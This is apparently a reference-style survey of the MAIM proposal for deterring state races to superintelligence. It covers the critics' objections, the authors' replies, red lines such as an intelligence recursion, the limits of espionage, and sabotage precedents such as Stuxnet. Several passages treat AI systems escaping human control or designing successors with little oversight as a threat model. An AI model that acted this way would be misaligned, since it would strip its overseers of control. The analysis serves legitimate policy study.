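# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: objections to the proposal and its authors' replies

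## What the proposal says and who objected

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which a state holds back from seeking dominance through artificial intelligence because it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt before it succeeds. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which any first strike would bring devastating retaliation. The idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models.

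*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of the proposal by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), opens with an earlier case of threats against datacenters. In 2023 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI development, which the signatories would enforce by airstrike if a country outside the agreement ran a rogue datacenter. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, by contrast, think such threats will arise without an agreement, because the great powers fear one another.

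### Superintelligence and the intelligence recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence, or ASI, as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Research and engineering are the tasks that matter most to their argument. Hendrycks later replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), written with Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety. They mention missile defences, new drones and destructive cyberweapons as things a superintelligence might design, but they give more weight to how its owner could develop and field one breakthrough after another, faster than anyone else. At the extreme, the owner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist.

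Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could get that far ahead of rivals who start only months behind through an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design the next generation. They distinguish this from AI-assisted research, where people still direct the work. In their example, a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI that does AI research at 100 times human pace, which in theory provides the labour of a million researchers. They assume that progress speeds up only tenfold, which leaves ample room for bottlenecks that extra researchers cannot clear, such as the computing time that experiments need. Even so, a decade of AI progress would fit into one year.

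This arithmetic is why a small lead worries them. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney, two analysts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025 and doubt that so narrow a gap could turn into dominance. But if the leader alone ran at ten times the old pace, it would make five years of ordinary progress in those six months. Much then depends on whether the follower can start its own recursion, or steal the leader's models, before the gap opens. Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to.

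Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of the leading companies are planning for a recursion. They cite Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has discussed doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, and they add that no state can rest its security on the hope that the companies are wrong. This gives a government a prudential reason to act on the possibility, but it doesn't prove how large the effect would be.

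### From fear to deterrence

If one state alone builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, that state can overpower its rivals. If it loses control, the system endangers every state, according to the Center for AI Safety's summary of the paper in *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. Rivals therefore have reason to fear the project whatever its owner intends. Promises help little, because nobody could enforce them afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by an American promise to use the system only for peaceful purposes. They also think a recursion makes losing control more likely, because AI systems would design their successors with little human oversight, so they expect even a state's allies to worry.

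A capable state can also spy on a rival's AI project and disable it, because frontier AI depends on large, conspicuous datacenters and on companies with weak security. Every great power knows this about the others. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a state seeking an AI monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion". They call any cyber or physical attack meant to disable a rival's AI project a maiming attack. They describe such attacks as preventive, while the September reply mostly uses the word "preemption". "Preventive" is more exact, because strategists usually keep "preemption" for a strike against an enemy who is about to attack, and a maiming attack would come earlier, to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage.

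Critics point out that the threat deters only if the racing state also prefers a negotiated slowdown to the risk of war. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (Delaney, 2025), a later review of the debate, makes this a separate premise, alongside the premises that China expects a sole American superintelligence to disempower it and that China would attack to prevent this. Delaney casts the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur for simplicity, but the reasoning also works with the roles swapped, and Russia may have more reason than China to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Someone who accepts that China would be afraid and would attack can still doubt that Washington would back down. If it would not, the same fears lead to war.

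### The ladder and the measures to steady it

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the options open to a worried state on an escalation ladder, an ordered list of hostile steps, from mild to severe, that lets each side read the other's intentions:

1. espionage
2. covert sabotage
3. overt cyberattack
4. physical attack on AI infrastructure
5. broader hostilities, which threaten things other than AI

Espionage doesn't disable anything itself, but it is on the ladder because a state must know about a project to judge or sabotage it. The ordering of the steps gives the racing state several chances to stop. Abecassis points out in the MIRI essay that this order also suits an attacker who is unsure whether the milder steps work and has to try them to learn whether anything harsher is necessary.

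The authors do not expect this arrangement to stay stable on its own, because fear of a rival's project could lead to hasty attacks or attacks on the wrong facility. They want states to define the escalation ladder in advance, so that anyone is less likely to mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also want datacenters in remote places, where an attack would endanger fewer civilians. Inspections, which AI systems might assist, would help states tell a threatening project from a datacenter that only runs consumer services. States would also keep AI chips away from rogue actors, who are not party to the arrangement.

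The oddest item on the list is a request not to harden AI projects against attack, since governments ordinarily protect what they value. But MAIM works only as long as everyone's projects stay vulnerable to attack. Rivals would see a heavily fortified project as a bid for dominance and might decide to strike while they still can.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the minimal form of the regime needs no new treaty. More stable forms would add enforcement and verification, meaning technical or institutional ways to check that a rival keeps to agreed limits on AI. They hope only that the regime can hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better.

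Deterrence is one of three pillars in the paper. The others are nonproliferation, which aims to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness, which covers military use of AI, domestic chip manufacturing and related policies. Deterrence and nonproliferation conflict over security. According to the Center for AI Safety's summary, nonproliferation requires developers to guard model weights, the files that hold a trained model, like classified secrets. Deterrence requires that great powers be able to observe and disable one another's projects. A laboratory would therefore need defences that stop a criminal gang but let in a foreign intelligence service. Delaney argues that anyone who favours MAIM should not pursue "cybersecurity level 5", a standard meant to withstand the most capable states, because a rival that can observe a project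 and attack it by cyber means has less reason to use missiles.

### A forecast and a recommendation

The paper makes a descriptive claim and a normative one. The descriptive claim is that MAIM is already the default, because states can disable each other's AI projects and have reason to do so when a rival gets close to dominance. The normative claim is that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability and make it more stable. Wildeford and Delaney found it unclear which claim the authors meant, and chose to assess only the descriptive one. In the later review, Delaney concluded that the paper defends both and that some published responses had confused them.

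This distinction affects which objections count against which claim. Proof that governments would never dare to attack a datacenter would refute the forecast, but a government might still want to build such a regime. Evidence that they would attack would not show that the regime is desirable. Delaney also states the normative claim more specifically, saying that the safest likely path is for the United States and China to raise their AI capabilities slowly and together, under a standing threat of sabotage. Whether that is better than an American race depends on questions the descriptive argument does not address, such as how bad a nuclear war would be and how hard it is to make a superintelligence safe.

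The claim that MAIM is "already the default" is partly about the present, that AI projects are exposed to sabotage. The rest concerns what governments are willing to do, and the evidence for that was thin in 2025. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis asks why the world does not already see threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, aimed at stopping AI progress. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that building superintelligence is not yet widely considered a grave escalation. They expect norms to shift as security officials grasp the stakes, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. That expectation is reasonable, but it makes this part of the claim a prediction that depends on governments coming to believe what the authors believe about superintelligence.

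Hendrycks and colleagues state in a list of questions and answers that they do not advocate attacks. They say that the threats arise from the situation and that their recommendations are meant to keep those threats under control. In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja are blunter, writing that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI entirely on their own. They also describe the threat of sabotage as self-defence when a rival is bidding for complete power. Deterrence theorists can hardly avoid endorsing attacks under some conditions, since a threat does not deter if no one would ever carry it out, but this means the earlier disclaimer rules out less than it seems to.

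### The exchange from 2025 to 2026

The first substantial criticism came from RAND, the American policy research organisation, on 13 March 2025, the same month as the paper. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. In April, Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence point by point, crediting some of the points to the RAND commentary. Abecassis, in an essay for MIRI dated 11 April, tested the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and found its main weakness in the red lines, the thresholds that are meant to trigger the threatened response when crossed.

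In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 14 August 2025), Jason Ross Arnold, who chairs the political science department at Virginia Commonwealth University, argued that the United States and China cannot monitor each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work safely. He is otherwise sympathetic to the idea and calls it a necessary starting point.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to all of these critics on 22 September in AI Frontiers, the magazine that had published Arnold's critique. Hendrycks, the proposal's lead author, is the magazine's editor-in-chief, and the Center for AI Safety funds it. Khoja is not one of the paper's three authors, but they thank Khoja in it for "close involvement". They also thank Iskander Rehman, the lead author of the RAND commentary.

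Delaney's review, published on 9 December 2025, collects the strongest reasons on each side and gives rough odds for each premise. Delaney notes that the critics at RAND, IAPS and MIRI speak for themselves, not their organisations, and thanks Abecassis and Khoja for discussion and comments. These people form a small circle and read each other's drafts, so an objection that several of them share is weaker evidence than it would be if it came from strangers.

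Criticism at RAND has since led to rival proposals. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States focus on withstanding the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities, however that arrival unfolds. RAND has also published a study of the AGI race as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each country hurries because it fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive advantage.

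## Arguments from deterrence theory: the nuclear comparison and red lines

Most early critics judged MAIM by what strategists already knew about deterrence, especially nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear retaliation so likely that neither side dares to strike first. They consider four of these absent from MAIM and three uncertain.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Under MAIM | Their reason |
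|---|---|---|
| A clear red line, the launch of a weapon | Absent | No step in AI development is as unmistakable as a launch |
| Each side can see an attack coming | Absent | A state might hide a project, and outsiders may misjudge how dangerous a visible one is |
| The victim knows who attacked | Absent | Advanced AI could imitate another state's methods, or attack with no clear operator |
| Retaliatory forces survive a first strike | Uncertain | Nobody knows what future AI attacks could disable |
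| Retaliation gets through | Uncertain | A state can rebuild datacenters or move its training elsewhere |
| Owners keep control of the weapons | Uncertain | An advanced AI system might escape human control |
| Both sides understand all of this | Absent | Governments do not yet operate on MAIM's principles |

Mazarr has a more basic objection to the comparison. During the Cold War each superpower kept a second strike, the ability to retaliate after an enemy's first attack. Neither could disarm the other by attacking first, so neither gained anything by hurrying. Both explored weapons that might have changed this, but Mazarr says their leaders always recognised that a large nuclear strike would be futile. MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD" because it makes the first strike a standing policy. A nuclear power can wait without losing its ability to retaliate, but a state that waits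 while its rival nears superintelligence may lose the ability to respond. Frelinger and Mueller also take the Cold War as their model for a resilient AI industry, which is nearly the opposite of leaving the industry exposed to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja find such comparisons unhelpful. They call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and say the case for MAIM depends on features particular to AI. MAIM works by preemption, so it doesn't require an arsenal that can survive a first strike or proof of who attacked whom. They prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

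Iran is the better comparison. Wildeford and Delaney note in a footnote that building the bomb is already the red line for countries outside the recognised nuclear powers, and MAIM treats a bid for superintelligence in much the same way. But unlike Iran, the United States and China can both answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

The reply on attribution is only partly right. A state whose training runs keep failing has less reason to race, whoever is responsible. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want to use early sabotage to signal to a state that it has crossed a line, and anonymous sabotage does this poorly because the victim may blame faulty hardware or not know whose terms to meet.

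Hendrycks and colleagues initially used the nuclear parallel as more than a teaching aid. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, they foresaw "a dynamic similar to nuclear Mutual Assured Destruction", in which no power dares to grab for a monopoly. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time op-ed summarising their paper, they recalled how the pursuit of nuclear monopoly gave way to "the stability of MAD" and predicted a parallel course for AI. They were using the nuclear record as a reason to expect stability, but that record doesn't support a regime built on preemption. They also wrote that states' readiness to maim must be common knowledge, meaning that every state knows of it, knows that the others know, and so on. Wildeford and Delaney found this mutual understanding missing. Even without the nuclear comparison, MAIM still needs that understanding, a line that rivals can recognise,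 and sabotage that works.

### Denial, punishment and the cost of trying

Abecassis, in the MIRI essay, tests MAIM against deterrence in general instead of the nuclear case. The checklist draws on *Understanding Deterrence*, an earlier work by Mazarr, and sets seven conditions:

1. The racing state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the line.
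3. The deterrer can communicate the line clearly.
4. The racer believes that the deterrer is able to carry out the threat.
5. The racer believes that the deterrer is willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs the racer's potential gain.
7. The racer responds to costs and benefits.

Nothing on this list depends on retaliation, so the distinction between MAIM and MAD does not answer any of it. Abecassis concludes that MAIM in its original form is unlikely to be effective or stable, and doubts both the threat itself and the red lines.

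Maiming attacks are primarily a form of deterrence by denial, which discourages an action by making it likely to fail, as arming an ally against invasion does. Deterrence by punishment threatens further harm beyond the failure, as economic sanctions do. Abecassis notes that strategists often consider denial more stable, but that it may be too weak unless it makes failure almost certain. Abecassis expects sabotage only to delay a project, and doubts that a delay would discourage a state that hopes for world dominance or fears a rival's. The deterrer would then have to threaten targets other than AI, which the top of the escalation ladder already allows. At that stage MAIM becomes deterrence by punishment, with a higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

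Leaders might still hold back, because many are averse to risk and the near-certainty of losing an enormous investment could deter them even if the expected return favoured the gamble. Abecassis grants this, but adds that fear of a rival may make leaders bolder than usual. Where private firms do the work, a government may also come to see interfering with them as more dangerous than leaving them alone.

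Rehman and colleagues at RAND had already raised a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply: halting one's own AI development has "essentially the same costs" as suffering a maiming attack, because the state loses the programme either way. On this view, the state might as well try to continue its programme.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Let q be the chance that sabotage succeeds, G the gain from winning the race, and K the extra cost a state bears by trying instead of stopping. Count stopping as zero. Successful sabotage also leaves the state with nothing, so an attempt is worth (1 − q)G − K on average, and a state that goes by averages races if

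(1 − q)G > K.

Suppose that sabotage works nine times in ten (q = 0.9) and the gain is 100. Then (1 − 0.9) × 100 = 10, so K must exceed 10 to deter. If sabotage worked 99 times in 100, K would only have to exceed 1. But if K is zero, as the RAND objection implies, even sabotage that works 99 times in 100 does not deter. Denial raises q and punishment raises K, so a deterrer that doubts its sabotage will work has to rely more on punishment.

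The RAND premise is too strong. A state whose datacenters are destroyed loses the chips and ordinary AI business it would have kept by stopping short of a red line. K also includes the risk of war. The gain is uncertain too. It is smaller if leaders fear losing control of the system, and larger if they think a rival will build one if they don't.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to race whatever the consequences. That rival would have to divert resources from research to hardening its datacenters. If it hardened them and refused to negotiate, other states would have ample evidence of its intentions and could justify harsher steps. And if states tied their threats to especially risky methods, above all an intelligence recursion, they could push the rival towards safer ones.

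The argument about safer methods is the best part of this reply. Suppose a recursion would be worth 100 but rivals would stop it nine times in ten, giving it an average value of 10. Slower research under human direction would be worth 40, but rivals would stop it only one time in five, so its average value would be 32. The threat would not stop the race, but it would give the racer a reason to choose the slower method.

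Even so, this is a much weaker claim than the original one, that no power would dare to make the attempt. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that in practice no state would bid for dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected so robust a response. This restates the original claim, and they offer little to show that the expected harm would be great enough to deter a state. They do establish that MAIM could be worth having even if it failed to deter, provided that rivals can tell a recursion from slower research.

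### Can a recursion serve as a red line?

In a post on X that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks proposed the recursion as an example of a red line. He expected a recursion to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it.

Abecassis objects that a state could reach the forbidden outcome by salami slicing, taking steps too small for any one of them to justify a response, and Wildeford and Delaney make the same objection. Strategists know the problem from Ukraine and Taiwan. In AI it can happen without anyone intending it, because each new model speeds up its developers' research a little more than the one before.

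Drawing the line earlier, at the capabilities that would make a recursion possible, is difficult because developers improve many capabilities at once. A model that programs better than any before it is probably also better at AI research, even if nobody intended that, so a state can't easily forbid one skill and permit the other. Developers also struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can add abilities after the main training run, through further training or through software that lets the model act as an agent.

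An intelligence recursion may also happen too fast or too late to be a useful trigger. Abecassis notes that some people find it plausible that a recursion could move faster than any state could respond. Even a slower recursion would leave little room for error, because a state responding to it would be acting about as late as possible.

Mazarr also expects gradual progress, but finds it reassuring. If superintelligence arrives in many small steps, and unevenly across fields, a rival has no obvious moment to attack. But there is also no moment when one state could impose its will on everyone else, so the rival has less reason to attack. The recursion line is useful only if the change is sharp enough for rivals to recognise and slow enough for them to stop.

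Hendrycks and Khoja think this middle case is the likely one. They say most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. That much time would resolve the worry about speed but not the problem of salami slicing, because rivals can use the time only once they realise that the recursion has begun.

Figures from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show how hard that might be. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, so it was not a recursion, which has to be fully autonomous. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had said that the company's AI could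 not yet design its own successor, although Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the company's code.

The rise gives some support to each side. It took six months rather than days, and Anthropic could measure it. But no month between February and August stands out as the time when a rival should have acted, and a threshold of 50% or 90% would be just as arbitrary. Even at 100%, a company could have an employee approve every step without reading it and say that people were still in charge.

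Outsiders have trouble interpreting such evidence even with the company's help. The nonprofit evaluator METR studied internal data and interviewed staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed much of this speedup to AI, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Hendrycks and colleagues had assumed a tenfold speedup for a recursion. A rival waiting for a tenfold speedup would have to decide how to respond to a twofold one, and then to a fourfold one. Benchmark scores are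 easier to obtain but may be little help. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that these scores may not reflect how far companies have automated research in practice.

### Ambiguous lines

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Laws also constrain people despite containing vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat tied to something as vague as "AGI" would not work, and want governments to keep talking so that each learns how the other would respond to specific developments.

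They are right that deterrence can survive some vagueness. Abecassis's own example of deterrence, American policy on Taiwan, is deliberately ambiguous. But everyone would know if China had invaded Taiwan or the American grid had gone down. The uncertainty is about how the United States would respond, or how much damage it would tolerate. By contrast, a rival may not know whether a recursion has happened at all. The legal comparison has a similar weakness, because a court decides what was reasonable after hearing evidence, and no court can summon an AI laboratory's records on behalf of a foreign power.

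The cyber example also works against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American policy, stated in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, as a reason for China to fear that a cyberattack on an American AI project would bring a nuclear response. If the policy deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on datacenters.

### Threats that need transparency, and transparency that needs threats

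Better information would ease most of these difficulties. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of maiming to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to respond to a crossed red line unless it can detect the crossing, and it is relying on the threat to gain that ability. The state could avoid the circularity by threatening other targets, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis calls this apparently unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail.

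Abecassis would draw the red lines much earlier, at advanced chip fabrication or at the concentration of computing power in datacenters. Rivals could monitor these with less cooperation. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves stress that frontier datacenters are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. Earlier lines would also leave more time to respond. But they would prevent advanced AI altogether and delay its benefits, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep developing AI that does not threaten the balance of power.

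AI companies have begun to discuss limits in between. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A loss limit is numerical, unlike the recursion line. But loss does not reflect what later training adds, so a state could stay within the limit and still make its models considerably more capable.

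Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the objection that a recursion comes too late to serve as a red line by arguing that transparency would help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. This moves towards Abecassis's alternative, although they don't say where those lines should be. The reasoning remains circular, because they also say that enforcing finer restrictions requires transparency and verification. To get around this, they propose that states begin with the spying and sabotage they can already manage alone, then add inspections as both sides come to prefer them to racing without knowing each other's progress.

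That sequence is coherent, so the charge of circularity doesn't defeat the proposal. The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that companies will release some information without any threat of sabotage, but it will not be enough for a worried rival. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. The first threats would therefore have to rest on espionage, which has the weaknesses Arnold described in AI Frontiers.

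## The technical and historical record: can AI projects be watched and stopped?

A state that relies on espionage can make two kinds of mistake, and Arnold gives an example of each in the AI Frontiers critique. In the false positive, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, but the chips are actually for a national cloud computing service. Washington then sabotages a harmless project, and China may retaliate. In the false negative, American spies miss a powerful new model architecture (the basic design of a neural network), and China reaches superintelligence first.

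Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. Chips, computing power and datacenters are the easiest things for a spy to count, but they are poor measures of progress when it comes from better algorithms, new architectures or more efficient learning from data. Export controls may make them poorer still, because they give a rival extra reason to seek progress that a count of chips would miss. Mike Kuiken, who sits on a commission that advises Congress about China, told The Washington Times (2025) that engineers cut off from hardware will look for "alternative pathways and novel solutions".

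A project may also advance faster than a rival government can respond, because spies have to gather evidence and officials have to interpret it and decide what to do, while a laboratory can deploy a breakthrough at once. Development is also spread over many organisations. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites, and more in Europe. China can probably monitor American projects more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones, since American companies guard their secrets badly and an open society is easier to spy on. Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate, although many publish their models.

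Arnold's last reason is that spying is provocative and can also be a form of theft, because an agent who can read a laboratory's results closely enough to judge the danger can also copy its methods. Each side will respond with secrecy and counterespionage, and perhaps with disinformation that makes its own programme look less advanced. A defender of the paper, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's post, sees theft more favourably, arguing that stealing a model is arguably a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap that makes rivals afraid. That may be so, but a company that expects theft will close off the access that monitoring depends on.

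### DeepSeek-R1 and the failure to notice

Arnold's main evidence of surprise is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent far less on it than American companies spent on comparable models, and credited its algorithms for part of the saving. American share prices fell sharply. Arnold's source for the claim that the US government was surprised is an opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, which says that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations claimed not to have expected it.

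*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives more detail about the cost of training. DeepSeek's researchers trained a first version, R1-Zero, on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, then R1 itself on the same number of chips for about 80 hours. Preparing examples for the model to learn from took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or roughly $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour, which matches the figure in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

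That sum covers only turning an existing base model into R1. The base model cost about $6 million more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, worked through DeepSeek's account in *What went into training DeepSeek R1* and arrived at 2.66 million chip-hours, or about $5.3 million. Its analysts thought the company's numbers were, if anything, high for a model of that design.

Neither figure includes the cost of acquiring the hardware. Some analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* object that the widely quoted $5.6 million covers only chip rental, and that buying the chips would add tens of millions. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates total server spending at about $1.6 billion, including some servers shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek. So R1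 was cheap to train, but DeepSeek was not short of hardware. Anyone counting chips would have had good reason to take the company seriously, which weakens Arnold's use of DeepSeek as evidence against hardware as a proxy.

The training schedule supports Arnold better than the cost does. On Epoch AI's figures, the base model took about 55 days on 2,048 chips. The stages that produced R1 took under 12 days on 512 chips, about one in forty of the 20,000 or so H800s and H100s that SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek could use. Rivals counting chips might have identified the company, but they could hardly have told that a fortieth of its chips were being used to produce R1. Barnett and Scher (2025) raise the same problem in general terms in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI. They write that large initial training runs could be fairly easy to sabotage, but that rivals may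 get no early warning if a dangerous capability needs only a little further training on an existing model.

An intelligence recursion would need much more hardware than R1 did, because thousands of AI researchers would have to run at once and test their ideas. Rivals could probably find the datacenters and estimate their size from heat and power consumption. They would have more trouble telling what the datacenters were being used for, since running 10,000 copies of a model to do research looks much the same from outside as running 10,000 copies to answer customers.

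It is less clear how much the American government knew about DeepSeek beforehand, since most of what the intelligence agencies knew remains secret. The Cipher Brief article mentions reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn of 2024, and Chinese media had been running admiring profiles of the company since 2023. Tim Fist pointed out to the House science committee that DeepSeek's research was public and its reliance on American chips was known. He blamed a lack of technical expertise in government. A paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) attributes the shock to the mistaken assumption that China could not produce competitive AI at scale.

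DeepSeek did not hide its work, so the case shows little about whether a government could detect a project that was hidden. It does show that officials can overlook progress that others are describing in print. This is a different problem for MAIM from the one Arnold emphasises, and in some ways a more awkward one. A few people who read machine learning papers might have helped officials in January 2025, but more spies would not have helped much.

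Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden advances make conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence and is not a fault of MAIM. They have a point, because rejecting MAIM would not give governments better intelligence. Still, MAIM depends more on accurate intelligence than a strategy based on resilience does. Mazarr, who proposes such a strategy, also wants the best possible knowledge of Chinese AI, but hardened infrastructure would still offer protection if that knowledge turned out to be wrong. Under MAIM, a state acting on wrong intelligence could attack the wrong building, or attack the right one too late.

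### How hard it is to stop a project

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that frontier datacenters are vulnerable to sabotage because their size and heat make them hard to bury. They estimate that underground construction takes three to five times as long. If an ordinary datacenter took two years to build, a buried one would take six to ten, and rivals would have most of that time to notice the digging. Hendrycks and Khoja also point to the laboratories' weak security and to the supply of the best AI chips, which powerful states could block for months or years. A state could fix these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money it would rather put into the race.

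Chip supply is the slowest of these pressure points to have an effect. A blockade keeps a rival from adding chips but doesn't affect the ones it already has, so it is more useful years before a recursion than during one.

In the MIRI essay, Abecassis gives practical reasons to expect that sabotage would only delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and save copies as they go. If someone corrupts the run, they can return to the last good copy and lose only the work done since. An attack on hardware has to reach enough of it, but AI chips differ in make and sit in buildings run by different companies. Once the first machines fail, the operators of the others can protect them by turning off the power. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could divide its training among several sites.

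Saved copies are a good defence only if the developer knows which of them are clean, and Abecassis concedes that the developer might not notice the damage immediately. Delaney goes further, arguing that China might hide flaws in American models, or merely claim that it had, and leave the United States unable to trust them for military work. The sabotage would then succeed without interrupting training, because it would undermine the use of the models, which is what rivals fear.

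Critics and defenders also disagree about how many targets an attacker would have to hit. In 2026 Mazarr wrote that neither country could hit "hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland" without nuclear weapons. Delaney had written in December 2025 that computing power was still very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. Both could be right, because Mazarr is describing a country's AI industry, whereas a saboteur who wants to stop one frontier training run might need to disable only the few sites large enough to host it. But if the developer can continue more slowly at smaller sites, an attacker who wants a longer delay has to hit more of them, and the number of targets grows towards Mazarr's figure.

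The number will also depend on policy. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, and Frelinger and Mueller also want to make it more resilient. If the United States took this advice, the authors' description of AI projects as easy targets would gradually stop being true. The commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's post anticipated this and suggested that a state could threaten to attack a large underground datacenter while it was still being built. Construction is easier to see than an algorithm, but the state would have to threaten a site that had not yet trained any AI.

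### Stuxnet and Iran: delay or denial

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme, is the best-known case of one state sabotaging another's strategic technology by cyber means. Abecassis says that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and counts this as a successful attack. If an attack disabled the same share of a datacenter's chips, and training speed depended only on the number of working chips, a 100-day training run would take about 112 days. The real delay could be longer, because the chips work in close coordination and a few failures can hold up the rest, but a result like Stuxnet's would still delay an AI project rather than end it.

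In their comparison with Iran, Hendrycks and Khoja refer to the "ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". As "ongoing" implies, preemption had not ended the programme by the time they wrote in September 2025, some fifteen years after Stuxnet came to light. But Iran still had no nuclear weapon. Repeated delays had more or less kept it from getting one, although sanctions and diplomacy were also used throughout and nobody can say how much of the result was due to sabotage. Since Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off superintelligence only for some years, fifteen years of delay would count as a success.

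Saboteurs may not get so many attempts against an AI project. Barnett and Scher ask whether sabotage can be repeated, because each attack uses up a method and prompts the victim to improve its defences, until perhaps no methods are left. Time also matters more in an AI project. Delaney counts sabotage as significant if it sets American AI back by at least six months. At the ordinary pace, that would roughly cancel the American lead that Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025, and China could catch up. But once a recursion is running at ten times the old pace, a laboratory that recovers from an attack makes up six months of ordinary progress in less than three weeks. Delay is therefore most useful before a recursion begins, and afterwards helps only if the follower can use the pause to catch up or the two sides use it to negotiate.

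Iran can no longer serve as an example of preemption that stayed limited, because the United States and Israel went to war with it on 28 February 2026. Years of lesser measures against a much weaker state had not settled the dispute. The war doesn't prove that sabotage leads to war, since states have several reasons to fight and Iran had been an enemy of both countries for decades.

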